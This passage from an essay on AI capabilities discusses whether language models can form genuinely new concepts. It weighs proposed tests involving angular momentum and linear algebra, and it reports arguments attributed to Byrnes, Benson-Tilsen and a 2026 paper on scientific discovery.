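He suggested a test much like Byrnes's, using angular momentum, the quantity of rotation that a spinning object keeps unless something twists it. The model would train on text that covers momentum and rotation but never mentions angular momentum. The test would be whether it could then answer questions about angular momentum, given a few examples and time to think. When asked about this later, he called the example underspecified and said that a reasoning model's success would no longer surprise him much. Physicists had worked out angular momentum in detail before anyone clearly formulated the cross product, the operation that textbooks now use to define it. Anyone running the test would have to decide whether to include the cross product in the training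 text. Including it would supply much of the concept, while leaving it out would give the model less to work with than a modern student has.

Another participant thought the search for wholly new concepts was a mistake, because creativity is mainly combining concepts, and clever people have better building blocks and search among them more efficiently. In this participant's view, models lack persistence and the habit of noticing when their work is poor, but more training could supply both. Benson-Tilsen replied that we learn little from comparing clever people with others, since nearly all children already have most of what matters. The two positions are closer than they seem if storing a combination can make a practically unreachable idea easy to find, as in the work on human concept learning. The open question is then whether a model can store its useful combinations and build on them.

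Scientific discovery would be a more demanding test. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that language models are good at finding patterns and are rapidly improving at formal proof, but lack a way to propose new explanations. Its main example is general relativity, which Einstein developed when little observational data suggested it. This is a single historical example, and the paper doesn't test what a model would do with the information Einstein had.

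Byrnes wrote in March 2026 that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models, despite impressive results in mathematics, had not produced useful new ways of framing problems. Counting solved problems can't settle this, because a difficult proof may use only familiar concepts. Byrnes also doubted that a closed group of language models could invent useful concepts and train them into its own weights. When a commenter pointed to a new system's success in mathematics, he objected that it relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, whereas people did mathematics for centuries without one. He then left the disagreement to be settled over time.

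The linear algebra experiment could distinguish between several of these views if it compared three versions of the same model on problems that go beyond the textbooks. The first would have frozen weights and the textbooks in its context. The second would have these too, along with long practice at learning from its own notes. The third would update its weights as it studied. If only the third succeeded, Byrnes would be right about frozen models. If the second succeeded, that would support his critic, and if all three failed, that would fit Benson-Tilsen's doubts about current training. Somebody would first have to decide which parts of modern mathematics, physics and computer science to remove from the training data, and training a capable model from scratch would be expensive.
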